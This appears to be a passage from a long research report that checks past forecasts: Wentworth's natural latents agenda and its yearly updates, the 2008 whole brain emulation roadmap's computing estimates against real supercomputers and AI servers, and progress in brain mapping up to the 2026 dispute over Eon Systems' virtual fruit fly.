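A latent variable is something a person or program does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. A natural latent is one that meets two conditions. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) states them for two observed parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and a latent Λ.

- **Mediation:** for anyone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
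- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to work out Λ. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H is entropy, the uncertainty that remains. An approximate version allows a small error ε in place of zero.

The bias of a loaded die satisfies mediation, because it accounts for everything the rolls have in common. It fails redundancy, because a single roll provides very little information about it. The colour of a bicycle in a photograph satisfies redundancy, because any small patch of the frame shows it, but fails mediation, because two patches may also share a shadow that the colour doesn't explain. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium satisfies both conditions, because separate chunks have the same temperature and their details are otherwise independent.

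The paper's main theorem is about translating concepts between minds. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents, each of which satisfies mediation. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, so that anyone with his concept could work out hers. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee exactly when her latent is natural.

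The proof starts from the fact that everything the two parts share has to pass through Bob's latent. If either part alone determines Alice's latent, then her latent is part of what they share, so Bob's latent must determine it. Conversely, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, because each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's guarantee has to hold for both choices, so each part alone must determine her latent, which is the redundancy condition.

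The theorem still holds approximately when its conditions do, which matters because the interesting cases are rarely exact. But Alice and Bob must already agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into parts, and some systems have no natural latent at all. The theorem describes what a concept must look like for translation to be guaranteed. Whether the concepts inside a real AI look like that is an empirical question, for which Wentworth and Lorell cite other people's evidence, including a 2024 study by Huh and colleagues suggesting that different neural networks largely converge on common internal representations.

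### Four years of updates

| Post | Progress | Slips | Odds and work remaining | Time until AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Early theorems on abstraction | – | Better than 50%; eight years (revealed in 2022) | Median of 10–15 years |
| December 2022 | Theory faster than expected | No efficient algorithms | Slightly more optimistic; seven years | 9–14 years |
| December 2023 | Natural latents | – | No new figure | No new figure |
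| December 2024 | Extensions of natural latents | Image editor failed; hope of a shared paradigm mostly gone | "Definitely below 50%"; must work 3–4 times faster | About 10 years, or 2–3 |
| December 2025 | A clearer list of open problems | Next theoretical step unknown | No figure | No figure |

The first slip was the clearest. In 2021 Wentworth hoped to have efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022. A year later he wrote that this "basically didn't happen". He and Jeffery Andrade had tried and failed to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A test on a small image-generating network went well, but he spent much of the year on conferences and on training new researchers. He did not report these algorithms in any later update. Measured from the original post, the overrun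 ratio was at least 7 by the end of 2025, though the ratio grows quickly when the original estimate is barely half a year.

He nevertheless became slightly more optimistic in 2022, because theory had gone better than he expected. He also thought that several researchers were converging on the problem of abstraction from different directions, and he gave a 40% chance that within one to two years the field would work mainly on decoding the internal language of neural networks. Although his plan spanned ten to fifteen years, he put 20–30% on AGI in about five years in the comments on *The Plan − 2022 Update*, with his median well beyond that.

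The setback came in 2024. Natural latents had dealt with what Wentworth considered the biggest flaw in his earlier mathematics, its poor handling of approximation, so he and Lorell tried to turn the theory into a product. They spent three to four months on an image editor that would let users change natural latents inside an image-generating network. They used the easiest and crudest method at each step, expecting to learn something even if it failed. In *The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024), Wentworth reported that the editor had not worked well and that they had learned little from it, and he called the project "a pretty major mistake". Several weeks of applying the theory to fluid mechanics also produced nothing notable.

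The bigger change that year was to the odds of success, because Wentworth had largely given up on the field adopting a shared paradigm and speeding up, which had been the basis for much of his optimism. He and Lorell estimated that they would have to become three to four times as productive to be roughly on track. He thought this possible because, by his own estimate, working with Lorell had already tripled his output. Help from elsewhere is limited, since Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of the field, estimates that the whole area has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers.

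Wentworth's timeline had also split into two scenarios. If the excitement about OpenAI's o1 and o3 reasoning models was overblown, which was his median guess, he expected AGI in about ten years and thought another AI winter was likely within a year or so. If it was not, he thought AI capable of broad self-improvement was perhaps two to three years away. No AI winter had come by October 2026, which counts somewhat against the longer scenario. In the shorter scenario, the deadline for self-improving AI falls between the end of 2026 and the end of 2027.

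By December 2025, Wentworth was describing natural latents as a major foothold and the search for the next one as "wide open". The theory may identify which quantities belong in a high-level description, such as the pressure and temperature of a gas, but it explains little about the laws that relate them. He understood even less about how a neural network comes to represent patterns in its environment, which he would need to know to read an AI's concepts. He had once allowed about three years for the core concepts, and four had passed.

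### Contact with real neural networks

*Natural Abstractions* (2023), by Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, was the main outside review. They formally proved several of Wentworth's results, including the Telephone Theorem, which holds roughly that information can travel a long way only if something conserves it at each step. They also criticised the agenda's progress, relevance to alignment and methods. They doubted that such theory was a good way to find out whether different minds share abstractions, and considered the slow results a worrying sign. In his reply, *Results don’t discuss encoding/representation of abstractions*, Wentworth mostly accepted that some key claims lacked theoretical support. He admitted that he had been overexcited about one of them and had relied on an intuition from physics that was "arguably not true in general at all".

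In 2022, Wentworth had noted that fast progress in theory and slow progress in practice can be a sign that the theory no longer matches reality. After the image editor failed, a commenter quoted this back to him and asked whether more theory would count as progress if nothing worked on deep learning. Wentworth answered that the practical work had been about as hard as he expected. He worried more that researchers would learn a great deal about today's networks and then find that it mattered little for future ones. For example, findings about a single model might be much less relevant to a system that behaves like a society of models in conversation.

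He also defended choosing image generators over language models. He cares about physical people and dogs more than about the words for them, and he thinks the path from pixels to physical objects is shorter than the path from text. Several commenters disagreed, one arguing that text maps more cleanly onto human concepts.

His argument is a reason not to study only current networks, but it is a weaker defence of having so few results on any network, since a theory of concepts that all minds share ought to work on the networks available now. The 2022 test that "worked quite well" had used a tiny network trained on handwritten digits, and Wentworth said in the comments that it had succeeded about as well as the image editor did. By 2024 his standard had risen. He now wanted to move one person's head, whereas in 2022 he had been content to move anything in the image in a natural way.

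Critics of the 2025 update challenged the theory itself. One thought Wentworth was generalising from too few examples and lumping together very different kinds of concept. The same commenter argued that ideas such as love and humour may depend on how human minds are built, in which case an AI would have no reason to arrive at them. This is a serious difficulty for the second step, because the target would probably need those concepts, which are harder cases than temperature.

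### Scoring a forecast that moves

The plan as a whole is not yet due, because AGI has not arrived and the eight-year estimate runs to the end of 2029. The forecast of a field-wide paradigm has about two months left, but Wentworth had mostly abandoned it two years before the deadline. His fallback, a workable approach of his own by the same date, looks doubtful because he was still searching for the next theoretical step in December 2025.

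Because Wentworth posted yearly updates, outsiders could see a missed milestone within twelve months instead of waiting until 2029. The posts also show which assumption failed when the odds fell, and they let readers check whether he follows his own rules. On the shorter of his 2024 timelines, the point when he had said he would change strategy fell between the end of 2024 and the middle of 2026. In December 2025 he still planned to work on foundations until "very late in the game", which is consistent with his rule only if he still believed in the longer timeline. He didn't say whether he did. Neither the 2023 nor the 2025 post gives new odds, and a commenter on the 2025 post asked how his timelines had changed.

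## The 2008 whole brain emulation roadmap and its forecasts of computing power

MIRI's researchers and Wentworth wanted to understand minds in general before anyone built one. Whole brain emulation would skip most of that understanding by scanning a particular brain in fine detail and running a software model faithful enough to behave as the original would. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) worked out what this would require of microscopes, neuroscience and computers. Its main forecasts are about computing power, but readers have quoted one of the years, 2019, as a date for emulation itself.

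### A feasibility study from Oxford

The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre that Bostrom founded at Oxford, held a two-day workshop in May 2007 for specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology. The report grew out of a white paper for the workshop and from participants' suggestions. IEET (2008), a think tank that Bostrom also founded, announced the report's publication in October 2008. Sandberg and Bostrom called it a first draft and stressed that much of it was speculative.

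"Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" was written to find out whether emulation was feasible and which unknowns mattered most. Its reasons for interest in emulation included basic neuroscience, the economic effects of copyable minds, "digital immortality" and tests of ideas in philosophy, but not making AI safe. It treated AI mainly as a competing technology that might remove some of the reasons for emulation, or as a tool that might speed up neuroscience.

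They also distinguished a simulation, which reproduces a system's outward behaviour, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of that behaviour. The field still uses this distinction. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, the model would probably invent one, while an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

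To build an emulation, engineers would need a complete list of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but they would not need to know why a given circuit produces a given thought. Emulation is feasible only if brains have what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, a level of detail below which the finer workings do not matter. Computers have such a level, so a programmer can copy a machine's logic without modelling the currents in its wires.

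### How emulation became a safety proposal

The argument that emulation would be a safer route to AGI came from a related group. Anna Salamon, who worked at MIRI, developed it with Carl Shulman. *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* (Salamon, 2011) reported an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit, the vast majority of whom thought emulation would be safer.

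She proposed three ways emulations could help. People already know a good deal about human psychology, so they could choose whom to copy and design suitable institutions in advance. Emulations could run fast and in many copies, which would make it easier for them to monitor later, less humanlike AI. Fast emulations would also have more time to think for each unit of available computing power, which would favour careful theory over brute force in designing that AI.

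The argument treats emulation as a step toward safe AGI. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on the same work, Salamon pointed out that emulated researchers could design AGI faster than human ones, so a world with emulations would soon change again. She hoped emulation would provide extra time. By her account, the United States built a nuclear bomb four years before the next country did. If a country with a similar lead ran emulations at a thousand times human speed, its researchers would experience those four years as four thousand and could use them to work on safety.

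She also gave the main counter-argument, which is that progress in the hardware, brain imaging or computational neuroscience needed for emulation also helps people build AI loosely modelled on the brain. Such AI would lack the familiar human values that make emulation attractive. A programme to develop emulation first could therefore lead to this more dangerous AI before emulation arrives. Salamon was least certain about this part of the case and concluded only that speeding up emulation was worth investigating.

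Later critics strengthened the objection by considering partial success. A finished emulation might be very useful for safety, but most programmes that make progress stop partway. A half-finished emulation programme would produce insights into how brains learn without producing a trustworthy person to run as an emulation.

So far, the leading AI systems have come from methods that use no brain scans, and emulation research has stayed small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it. The feared acceleration of AI has therefore not been large, though a much bigger emulation programme could still cause one. Salamon's hope is also weaker now, because other routes to advanced AI have moved far ahead.

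The first emulations might also be untrustworthy, since an imperfect copy of a good person may lack that person's good character. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, wrote that it would be reassuring if the first widely deployed emulations were mentally stable, loyal and humane, but, as his title implies, he did not take this for granted.

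The proposal has nonetheless lasted. Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* records a 2019 workshop on the subject. Randal Koene, the foundation's chairman and a participant in the 2007 Oxford meeting, opened the workshop. Foresight Institute's *2023 WBE Workshop Report* (2023) lists a keynote by Sandberg with three possibilities in its title, "Match Made in Heaven, Tortoise vs. Hare Race, or Too Little, Too Late?" In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues listed easier alignment among the field's ordinary motives.

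### Eleven levels and an informal poll

The computing power an emulation needs depends on how much detail it has to include. Sandberg and Bostrom adapted a scale of eleven levels that the neuroscientist John Fiala had introduced at the workshop.

- **Levels 1 to 3** are coarse. They run from general models of information processing, through maps of how brain regions connect, to populations of neurons represented by their average activity.
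- **Level 4** is a spiking neural network. It tracks when each neuron fires and the changing state of each synapse, the junction through which one neuron influences another.
- **Level 5**, electrophysiology, divides each neuron into small compartments and follows the voltages, currents and ion channels in each.
- **Level 6** adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and of metabolites, the small molecules that cells make and use.
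- **Levels 7 to 9** add proteins, then the states of protein complexes, then where those complexes sit inside the cell.
- **Levels 10 and 11** follow single molecules and quantum interactions.

Going down the scale, the physics becomes simpler, but the quantity of data and computation grows enormously.

An informal poll at the workshop found an apparent consensus that emulation would need levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models, while two thought the first emulations might need elements from level 8 or 9. The report doesn't give a full count of the answers, and its acknowledgements name only thirteen participants, so the poll reflects the views of a small group of interested experts.

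The 2019 date is for level 4, the least demanding level in the consensus range. Fiala thought level 4 was the minimum for capturing what distinguishes one brain from another, but that a full account of the brain's computation would probably require level 6 or finer. Others thought that capturing even an individual's distinctive properties would require at least level 5.

### The table

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the working memory needed to hold the model at each level and the processing power needed to run it in real time. They then calculated the earliest year in which $1 million would buy each. They used two trends for processing power, a slow one from commodity computers and a fast one from supercomputers. They told readers to subtract a fixed number of years from these dates for a "Manhattan project" with $1 billion to spend, and the $1 billion rows below apply that rule.

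| | Level 4: spiking network | Level 5: electrophysiology | Level 6: metabolites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the model | 10¹¹ neurons, 10¹⁵ connections | 10¹⁵ compartments, 10 variables each | 10¹⁶ compartments, 100 metabolites each |
| Memory (terabytes) | 8,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Operations per second | 10¹⁸ | 10²² | 10²⁵ |
| Memory, $1 million | 2019 | 2019 | 2029 |
| Memory, $1 billion | 2005 | 2005 | 2015 |
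| Processing, commodity trend, $1 million | 2042 | 2068 | 2087 |
| Processing, commodity trend, $1 billion | 2023 | 2049 | 2068 |
| Processing, supercomputer trend, $1 million | 2019 | 2033 | 2044 |
| Processing, supercomputer trend, $1 billion | 2008 | 2022 | 2033 |

The dates vary much more outside the consensus range. At level 10, which follows individual molecules, there would be enough processing power in 2111 on the fast trend and 2201 on the slow one.

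The well-known dates of 2019 and 2033 are the optimistic forecasts for levels 4 and 5. On the slow trend, the dates are 2042 and 2068.

### Working the extrapolation

The fast trend starts with Roadrunner, the top supercomputer of June 2008. It ran at 1.026 petaflops, where a petaflop is 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second, and cost about $100 million. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that performance would grow tenfold every 3.7 years. Level 4 needs 10¹⁸ operations per second, or one exaflop, so the wait is

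3.7 × log₁₀(10¹⁸ ÷ 1.026×10¹⁵) = 3.7 × 2.99 ≈ 11 years,

which gives 2019. For level 5 the logarithm is 6.99 and the wait is just under 26 years, which gives 2033.

This calculation reproduces every dated entry in the supercomputer column from level 4 down, but it starts from a machine that cost $100 million. The column heading gives the price as $1 million, which appears to be a mistake. A hundredth of the money buys a hundredth of the starting capacity, which adds 7.4 years to the wait (two tenfold increases at 3.7 years each). By the report's own price formula, $1 million would buy level 4 in about 2026 and level 5 in about 2041. The $1 billion row has the same problem. It implies that $1 billion would have bought an exaflop in 2008, when $100 million bought a thousandth of one.

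The commodity column fits a budget of $1 million. Comparing 2019 with 2042 therefore mixes two budgets and makes the choice of trend look more important than it is.

The computing requirements are also imprecise. For level 4, the table gives 10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations each and 1,000 time steps per second. Those multiply to 10¹⁹ operations per second, ten times the printed figure, which would move the forecast from 2019 to 2022. For level 5, the main table gives 10²² operations per second, but an appendix to the report gives 1.2×10¹⁸ for a compartment model with the same number of compartments. The discrepancy seems to come from whether the roughly one thousand operations per compartment cover a second of brain time or a single time step. With the appendix's figure, level 5 would also arrive in 2019.

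Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledged that these numbers were debatable, but argued that precision hardly mattered because a tenfold error shifts the date by only about five years. That is correct if the growth rate is right, but an error in the growth rate matters more because it changes the whole wait proportionally. If performance per dollar grew tenfold every 6.4 years, which is the effective rate of their commodity trend, a $100 million machine would reach level 4 in 2027 and level 5 in about 2053.

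The fast rate came from the Top500 list, which ranks supercomputers by speed and, as Sandberg and Bostrom noted, does not include prices. They suggested that the machines were improving quickly partly because each generation contained more processors. More processors usually cost more, so growth in the speed of the largest machines is a poor guide to growth in the computing power a fixed budget buys.

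### What the money bought

An exaflop computer arrived about three years late. In 2019 the fastest machine on the Top500 list was Summit, which ran at 0.149 exaflops and cost around $200 million. Frontier passed one exaflop in 2022, but cost around $600 million. Price aside, reaching an exaflop took 14 years from 2008 instead of the forecast 11, an overrun ratio of about 1.3. The list's leading machines still don't provide an exaflop for the forecast price of $100 million. El Capitan, which took first place in 2024 with 1.7 exaflops, also cost about $600 million, or roughly $350 million per exaflop.

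From Roadrunner to El Capitan, performance per dollar grew about 280-fold in a little over sixteen years, or tenfold every 6.7 years. That is close to the rate Sandberg and Bostrom had taken from commodity computers and much slower than tenfold every 3.7 years.

This comparison uses 64-bit arithmetic, the high-precision kind that the Top500 test measures. Since about 2017, chipmakers have put much of their effort into 16-bit matrix multiplication, which suits training neural networks. An emulation might tolerate low precision, and the roadmap's memory estimates allow only one byte for each state variable. The table below compares the roadmap's two trends with what $1 million bought in Nvidia's AI servers, at approximate list prices.

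| Petaflops for $1 million | 2019 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Roadmap, commodity trend | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| Roadmap, supercomputer trend | 10 | 750 |
| Bought, 64-bit arithmetic | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Bought, 16-bit matrix arithmetic | 5 | 36 |
| Needed for level 4 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The 2019 figures use the DGX-2, a server with sixteen processors that sold for $399,000. The 2026 figures use servers that have eight B200 processors and cost roughly $500,000 each. Neither price includes networking, buildings or electricity, and the roadmap's budgets are in 2007 dollars, so the comparison is accurate to within a factor of about two.

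The fast trend was nearly right in 2019 if computing power is measured at the 16-bit rate, the most generous measure. At that rate, $100 million would have bought about half an exaflop of DGX-2 servers that year and more than an exaflop of their successors in 2020. By 2026 the trend was about twenty times too high even on this measure. The slow trend was about right for 64-bit arithmetic in 2019. It is too high for today's AI servers, which sacrifice 64-bit speed, though El Capitan provides about 3 petaflops per million dollars.

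The 16-bit figures also overstate how fast the hardware could simulate a brain. They apply only to multiplying large matrices, and much of a brain simulation consists of updating separate neurons and synapses. For ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, these chips run at only about twice their 64-bit rate.

Memory fell further behind its forecast. For $1 million to buy 8,000 terabytes in 2019, the price had to drop to about 12 cents a gigabyte. The actual price that year was a few dollars a gigabyte, so the memory alone would have cost $25 million or more.

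Memory access speed is a separate constraint, and Sandberg and Bostrom gave no date for meeting it. They warned that memory capacity was growing faster than access speed, so updating everything in memory would take longer and longer. Colossus, the cluster that the AI company xAI switched on in 2024, illustrates the problem. Its first 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips could perform about 100 exaflops of 16-bit matrix arithmetic, a hundred times the level 4 requirement. Their combined memory was 8,000 terabytes, almost exactly what level 4 needs. But each chip takes about 24 milliseconds to read through its own memory, and a level 4 model that updates every synapse at each step needs a full pass every millisecond.

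Programmers can avoid most of those reads by updating a synapse only when a signal reaches it. If neurons fire once a second, as in one of the roadmap's worked examples, that cuts the traffic about a thousandfold. The chips must then exchange vast numbers of small messages, and the network between them limits the simulation's speed. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore name memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammal brains, ahead of processing power.

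Level 5 has no such workaround, because voltages change continuously. By the roadmap's numbers, a level 5 emulation would need about a hundred times the arithmetic throughput of the original Colossus and three hundred times its memory bandwidth. The 2033 forecast assumes that $100 million will buy such a machine. That forecast is not yet due, but it looks out of reach unless the requirement turns out to be far lower than the table gives.

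### From a date for hardware to a date for emulation

As a forecast of processing power, 2019 was a respectable estimate. Sandberg and Bostrom made it eleven years ahead and missed the first exaflop computer by three years, though they were much too optimistic about its price. The date was also not a strict "earliest year", because it assumed an emulation running in real time. A slower one needs less processing power, and they expected that early emulations might run slowly if computing power was the bottleneck.

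Salamon's safety argument depends on emulations that run a thousand times faster than people. These require a thousand times the hardware, which adds another eleven years on the fast trend, or about twenty at the growth rate since 2008. Even on the most optimistic reading, the machines for her four-thousand-year head start would arrive in 2030 at level 4 and in the mid-2040s at level 5.

Treating hardware forecasts as emulation forecasts began in the roadmap. Sandberg and Bostrom introduced the tables as estimates of computing capacity, but they concluded in the chapter that "full human brain emulations should be possible before mid-century" if electrophysiological models are enough. They treated the two dates as close because they thought computing power and funding for large scanning facilities were most likely to hold emulation back. If hardware is the last requirement to be met, emulation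 becomes possible when the hardware arrives.

Elsewhere in the report, Sandberg and Bostrom gave reasons to doubt this. A mass market drives improvements in computers, so their progress is fairly easy to extrapolate. Methods for identifying cell types, or for inferring a synapse's strength from an image, depended on a small number of researchers with little commercial support, and they considered those technologies the hardest to forecast. The dates therefore cover the part of the problem with the best data, which may not be the slowest part. Salamon already thought computational neuroscience was more likely to be the bottleneck.

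Later readers dropped what was left of the distinction between having enough computing power for an emulation and being able to produce one. One online summary said correctly that, if Moore's law continued, there would be enough computing capacity for a spiking network by 2019, but it gave 2029 for the level with metabolites. A commenter pointed out that 2029 was the date for memory alone, and that processing power would not suffice until 2044. The same comment said that the roadmap estimated "we could do a spiking neural network emulation in 2019", without mentioning that this date was for computing capacity and left out the scanning and neuroscience.

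Sandberg later forecast the arrival of emulation more carefully. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) combined computing power with funding, scanning and neuroscience, and allowed the slowest of these to differ between simulation runs.

The mid-century forecast is the only one in the roadmap's computing chapter about human emulation itself. It is conditional, and its date has not yet passed. Its condition is also unsettled, since Zanichelli and colleagues still list which biological details an emulation needs among the field's central unsolved problems.

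## Brain maps and simulated animals: what emulation research has delivered

Sandberg and Bostrom thought an emulation would need two capabilities besides computing power. Researchers would have to scan a brain finely enough to see individual synapses, then turn the images into a model whose parts behave like the originals. The 2008 roadmap gives few calendar years for this work and mostly uses phrases such as "near-term" or "today", so its expectations can be checked against events but most have no overrun ratio. In the table, a connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them.

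| Expectation in 2008 | When | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope with 1,000 beams | Within ten years | Met in part |
| Mapping and trial emulation of a small circuit in the visual cortex | "Near-term" | Met in part |
| Detailed connectome of the brain | "Very near future" | Overdue |
| Software that finds synapses in images | Likely, no date | Met |
| Emulation of an invertebrate | No obstacle to trying "today" | No accepted emulation |
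| Emulation of a simple mammal | One to two decades before mid-century | Not yet due |

### Faster microscopes, slow proofreading

To map a brain at this resolution, a machine cuts preserved tissue into slices tens of nanometres thick, and an electron microscope photographs each one. In 2008 the most suitable microscopes recorded about a million pixels a second, so one would have needed about 200 years to image ten cubic millimetres. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that a microscope with 1,000 beams, each working at that speed, would be feasible by 2018.

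No manufacturer was selling a 1,000-beam microscope by then. But in 2014 Zeiss had launched a microscope with 61 much faster beams. Its rated speed was just over a billion pixels a second, the same speed that the forecast design would have achieved with 1,000 slower beams.

The connectome prediction is harder to defend. Sandberg and Bostrom did not say which species they meant, but they thought microscopes already had the necessary resolution and what remained was to handle tissue and scale up. Their plan for a human brain required running 1,000 slicing machines, each ten times faster than the prototype, for three and a half years, and then 1,000 of the thousand-beam microscopes for almost four. Eighteen years later, nobody has mapped the whole brain of any mammal at this resolution.

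Image processing has improved more than scanning. In 2008 people traced cell membranes by hand, which took one to two hours per cubic micrometre. At that rate, tracing a fruit fly's brain, which is about 0.04 cubic millimetres, would have taken 20,000 to 40,000 working years. According to MIT's McGovern Institute, hundreds of scientists mapped one in six years with the help of AI tools and volunteer proofreaders. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per neuron fell from $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish.

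The software still makes mistakes, such as splitting one neuron into two or joining two into one, and people have to correct them. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for a whole mouse brain. Imaging would cost $200–300 million and keep 20 electron microscopes running for about five years. Human proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, at least 96% of the total. Sandberg and Bostrom had named image interpretation as a possible bottleneck, but they expected better computers to remove it.

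### A complete wiring diagram of a worm

*C. elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long, has 302 neurons, and researchers published its wiring in 1986. Individuals have the same set of neurons, so researchers can combine measurements from many worms. Sandberg and Bostrom made the worm one of their milestones, but they noted that nobody had detailed electrical measurements of its neurons because they are so small, and that flies or snails might prove easier. Forty years after the wiring diagram was published, researchers still have no accepted emulation of the worm.

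The diagram shows which neurons touch, but not what happens when one of them is active. It leaves out at least four things.

- **Connection strength.** The same signal can affect one neighbour strongly and another hardly at all. Some synapses are "silent" because they lack a receptor they need to respond normally, and in electron microscope images they look the same as working ones.
- **Signalling molecules.** Neurons also release chemicals that spread through the surrounding fluid and change how whole circuits behave. The roadmap counts more than 200 such neuromodulators in brains generally. In the worm, even protons carry a signal, which helps to control the rhythm of defecation.
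- **Neuron dynamics.** A neuron's response depends on its ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through its membrane. Recordings of its activity may not reveal which channels it has, because different combinations can produce the same activity.
- **Learning rules.** Synapses change with use. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that a human emulation without such changes would be a severely confused mind, unable to form new memories.

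To fill these gaps, researchers need to record and stimulate an animal's neurons and then map the same animal's wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues report that such paired datasets are exceptionally rare. They estimate that neural recording captures about a hundred times as much data as it did in 2008, but no method has yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once while resolving every spike. In the worm, researchers might be able to measure how each neuron affects the others with optogenetics, which uses light to switch chosen neurons on or off, but a complete survey of this kind is still a proposal.

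OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, is the best-known attempt to work with what was available. Its members built a physical simulation of the worm's body, with muscles that bend it through a simulated fluid, and software that simulates its nervous system at several levels of detail. The virtual body wriggles forward convincingly when programmers send its muscles a preset wave of contractions, but the simulated nervous system has not produced the worm's normal range of behaviour by itself. The project's lasting products are therefore shared tools and data, and its results suggest that the missing measurements matter more than the small number of neurons.

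Other groups have since reproduced specific worm behaviours using models constrained by the connectome and connected to a simulated body, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Sandberg and Bostrom would have called this organism simulation, an earlier milestone than emulation because it relies on data typical of the species rather than a scan of one individual.

### The fruit fly

In 2024 researchers published the complete connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom had picked out the fly as a promising subject and thought that a modest cluster of computers could already simulate its brain. A single graphics processor can now run a simulation of a fly's brain.

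Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a working model, also published in 2024, using a very simple description of a neuron known as leaky integrate-and-fire. The voltage Vᵢ of neuron i follows

τ × dVᵢ/dt = V₀ − Vᵢ + Iᵢ,

where V₀ is the resting voltage, τ sets how quickly the neuron returns to it, and Iᵢ is the input from other neurons. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. Each spike from neuron j then adds an amount proportional to sⱼ × nⱼᵢ to the input of neuron i. Here nⱼᵢ is the number of synapses from j to i, and sⱼ is +1 if neuron j excites its targets and −1 if it inhibits them.

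The synapse counts come directly from the map, while the signs come from machine learning software that infers each neuron's neurotransmitter from the images. Sandberg and Bostrom had seen few visible clues to the neurotransmitter beyond some broad categories, which proved too pessimistic.

They would probably also have expected such a simple model to fail. In a comparison in the roadmap, integrate-and-fire neurons reproduce 3 features of real firing patterns, against 19 for the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which take much more computation. Yet when the researchers activated the fly model's sugar-sensing or water-sensing neurons, it accurately predicted which neurons respond to tastes and which ones a fly needs to start feeding, according to the main result quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*. Such a reflex probably depends mostly on which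 neurons connect to which, and it does not require memory.

Press accounts disagree about the model's overall accuracy. Futurism gives 95%, while Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario* gives 91%. Either number can only describe agreement with selected experiments, because nobody has recorded every neuron in a fly brain to compare with the model.

### The fly that nobody uploaded

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems, where Shiu is a senior scientist, released a video of this brain model apparently walking, grooming and feeding in a virtual body. Co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called it the first embodied whole-brain emulation to produce several behaviours. According to Carboncopies, the chief executive then seemed to confirm that the company had uploaded a fruit fly, and the claim drew millions of views.

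Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026) describes how the system works. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world, such as food touching the body or dust on the antennae, become currents in particular sensory neurons. Activity spreads through the brain model, and the software reads a handful of output neurons. Two of them steer, one sets the forward speed and another extends the mouthparts. Vision needs a second published model, which predicts how the fly's visual neurons would respond and feeds those responses into the brain model.

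The simulation's weak point is the connection between brain and legs. A fly's motor neurons for walking are in its nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord, and the 2024 map covers only the brain. Eon therefore linked the brain model's output to movement patterns supplied by the body model, so the brain model can make the body turn or speed up but does not generate the realistic steps. The brain model also has no learning rules, so the simulated fly cannot form long-term memories.

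Neuroscientists raised these and other problems. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a Substack article on the dispute, reports that they asked for the data and for evidence of known brain activity, such as the pattern that tracks which way a fly is facing. Some accused the company of misleading conduct. Kenneth Hayworth, who took part in the 2007 Oxford workshop and advises Eon, wrote in a comment quoted in Mindplex magazine's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* that he had warned against saying "uploaded" without very good evidence. Robin Hanson, another adviser from the same workshop, reposted the comment. Eon's own explanation, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), was much more modest than the publicity. It called the fly "still very much a work-in-progress" and acknowledged that the company had built on other groups' published models.

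An experiment published that August shows why a video of lifelike movement is poor evidence that a brain model is faithful. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Tuthill and colleagues connected the worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body. They trained an artificial neural network between the two by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for getting closer to a goal, until the worm's motor neurons drove the fly's legs. The virtual fly walked very realistically, although a worm has no legs and its brain contains no information about walking, because the trained network had learned to compensate. One reviewer of the paper thought its main purpose was to dispel Eon's claims, but the experiment does not show that Eon's fly works in the same way.

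In 2026 researchers released a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, including the nerve cord. The map covers about 166,700 neurons, according to Popular AI's *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (2026). Programmers soon built demonstrations in which it played video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), Mineault found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could inspect did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber demonstration's creator said it was overtrained on a single song and failed on others.

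*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that emulation has clearer milestones than other routes to AGI. That is true of scanning resolution and simulation speed, but less so of emulation itself, because the field has no standard tests for it, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. After the Eon dispute, Carboncopies called for agreed success criteria. The roadmap had already suggested a good test for an invertebrate, which is to train an animal before scanning it and then check whether the emulation responds as the animal was trained to. Nobody has published an emulation that passes this test. By the roadmap's definitions, Eon's fly is an organism simulation with an unusually detailed brain.

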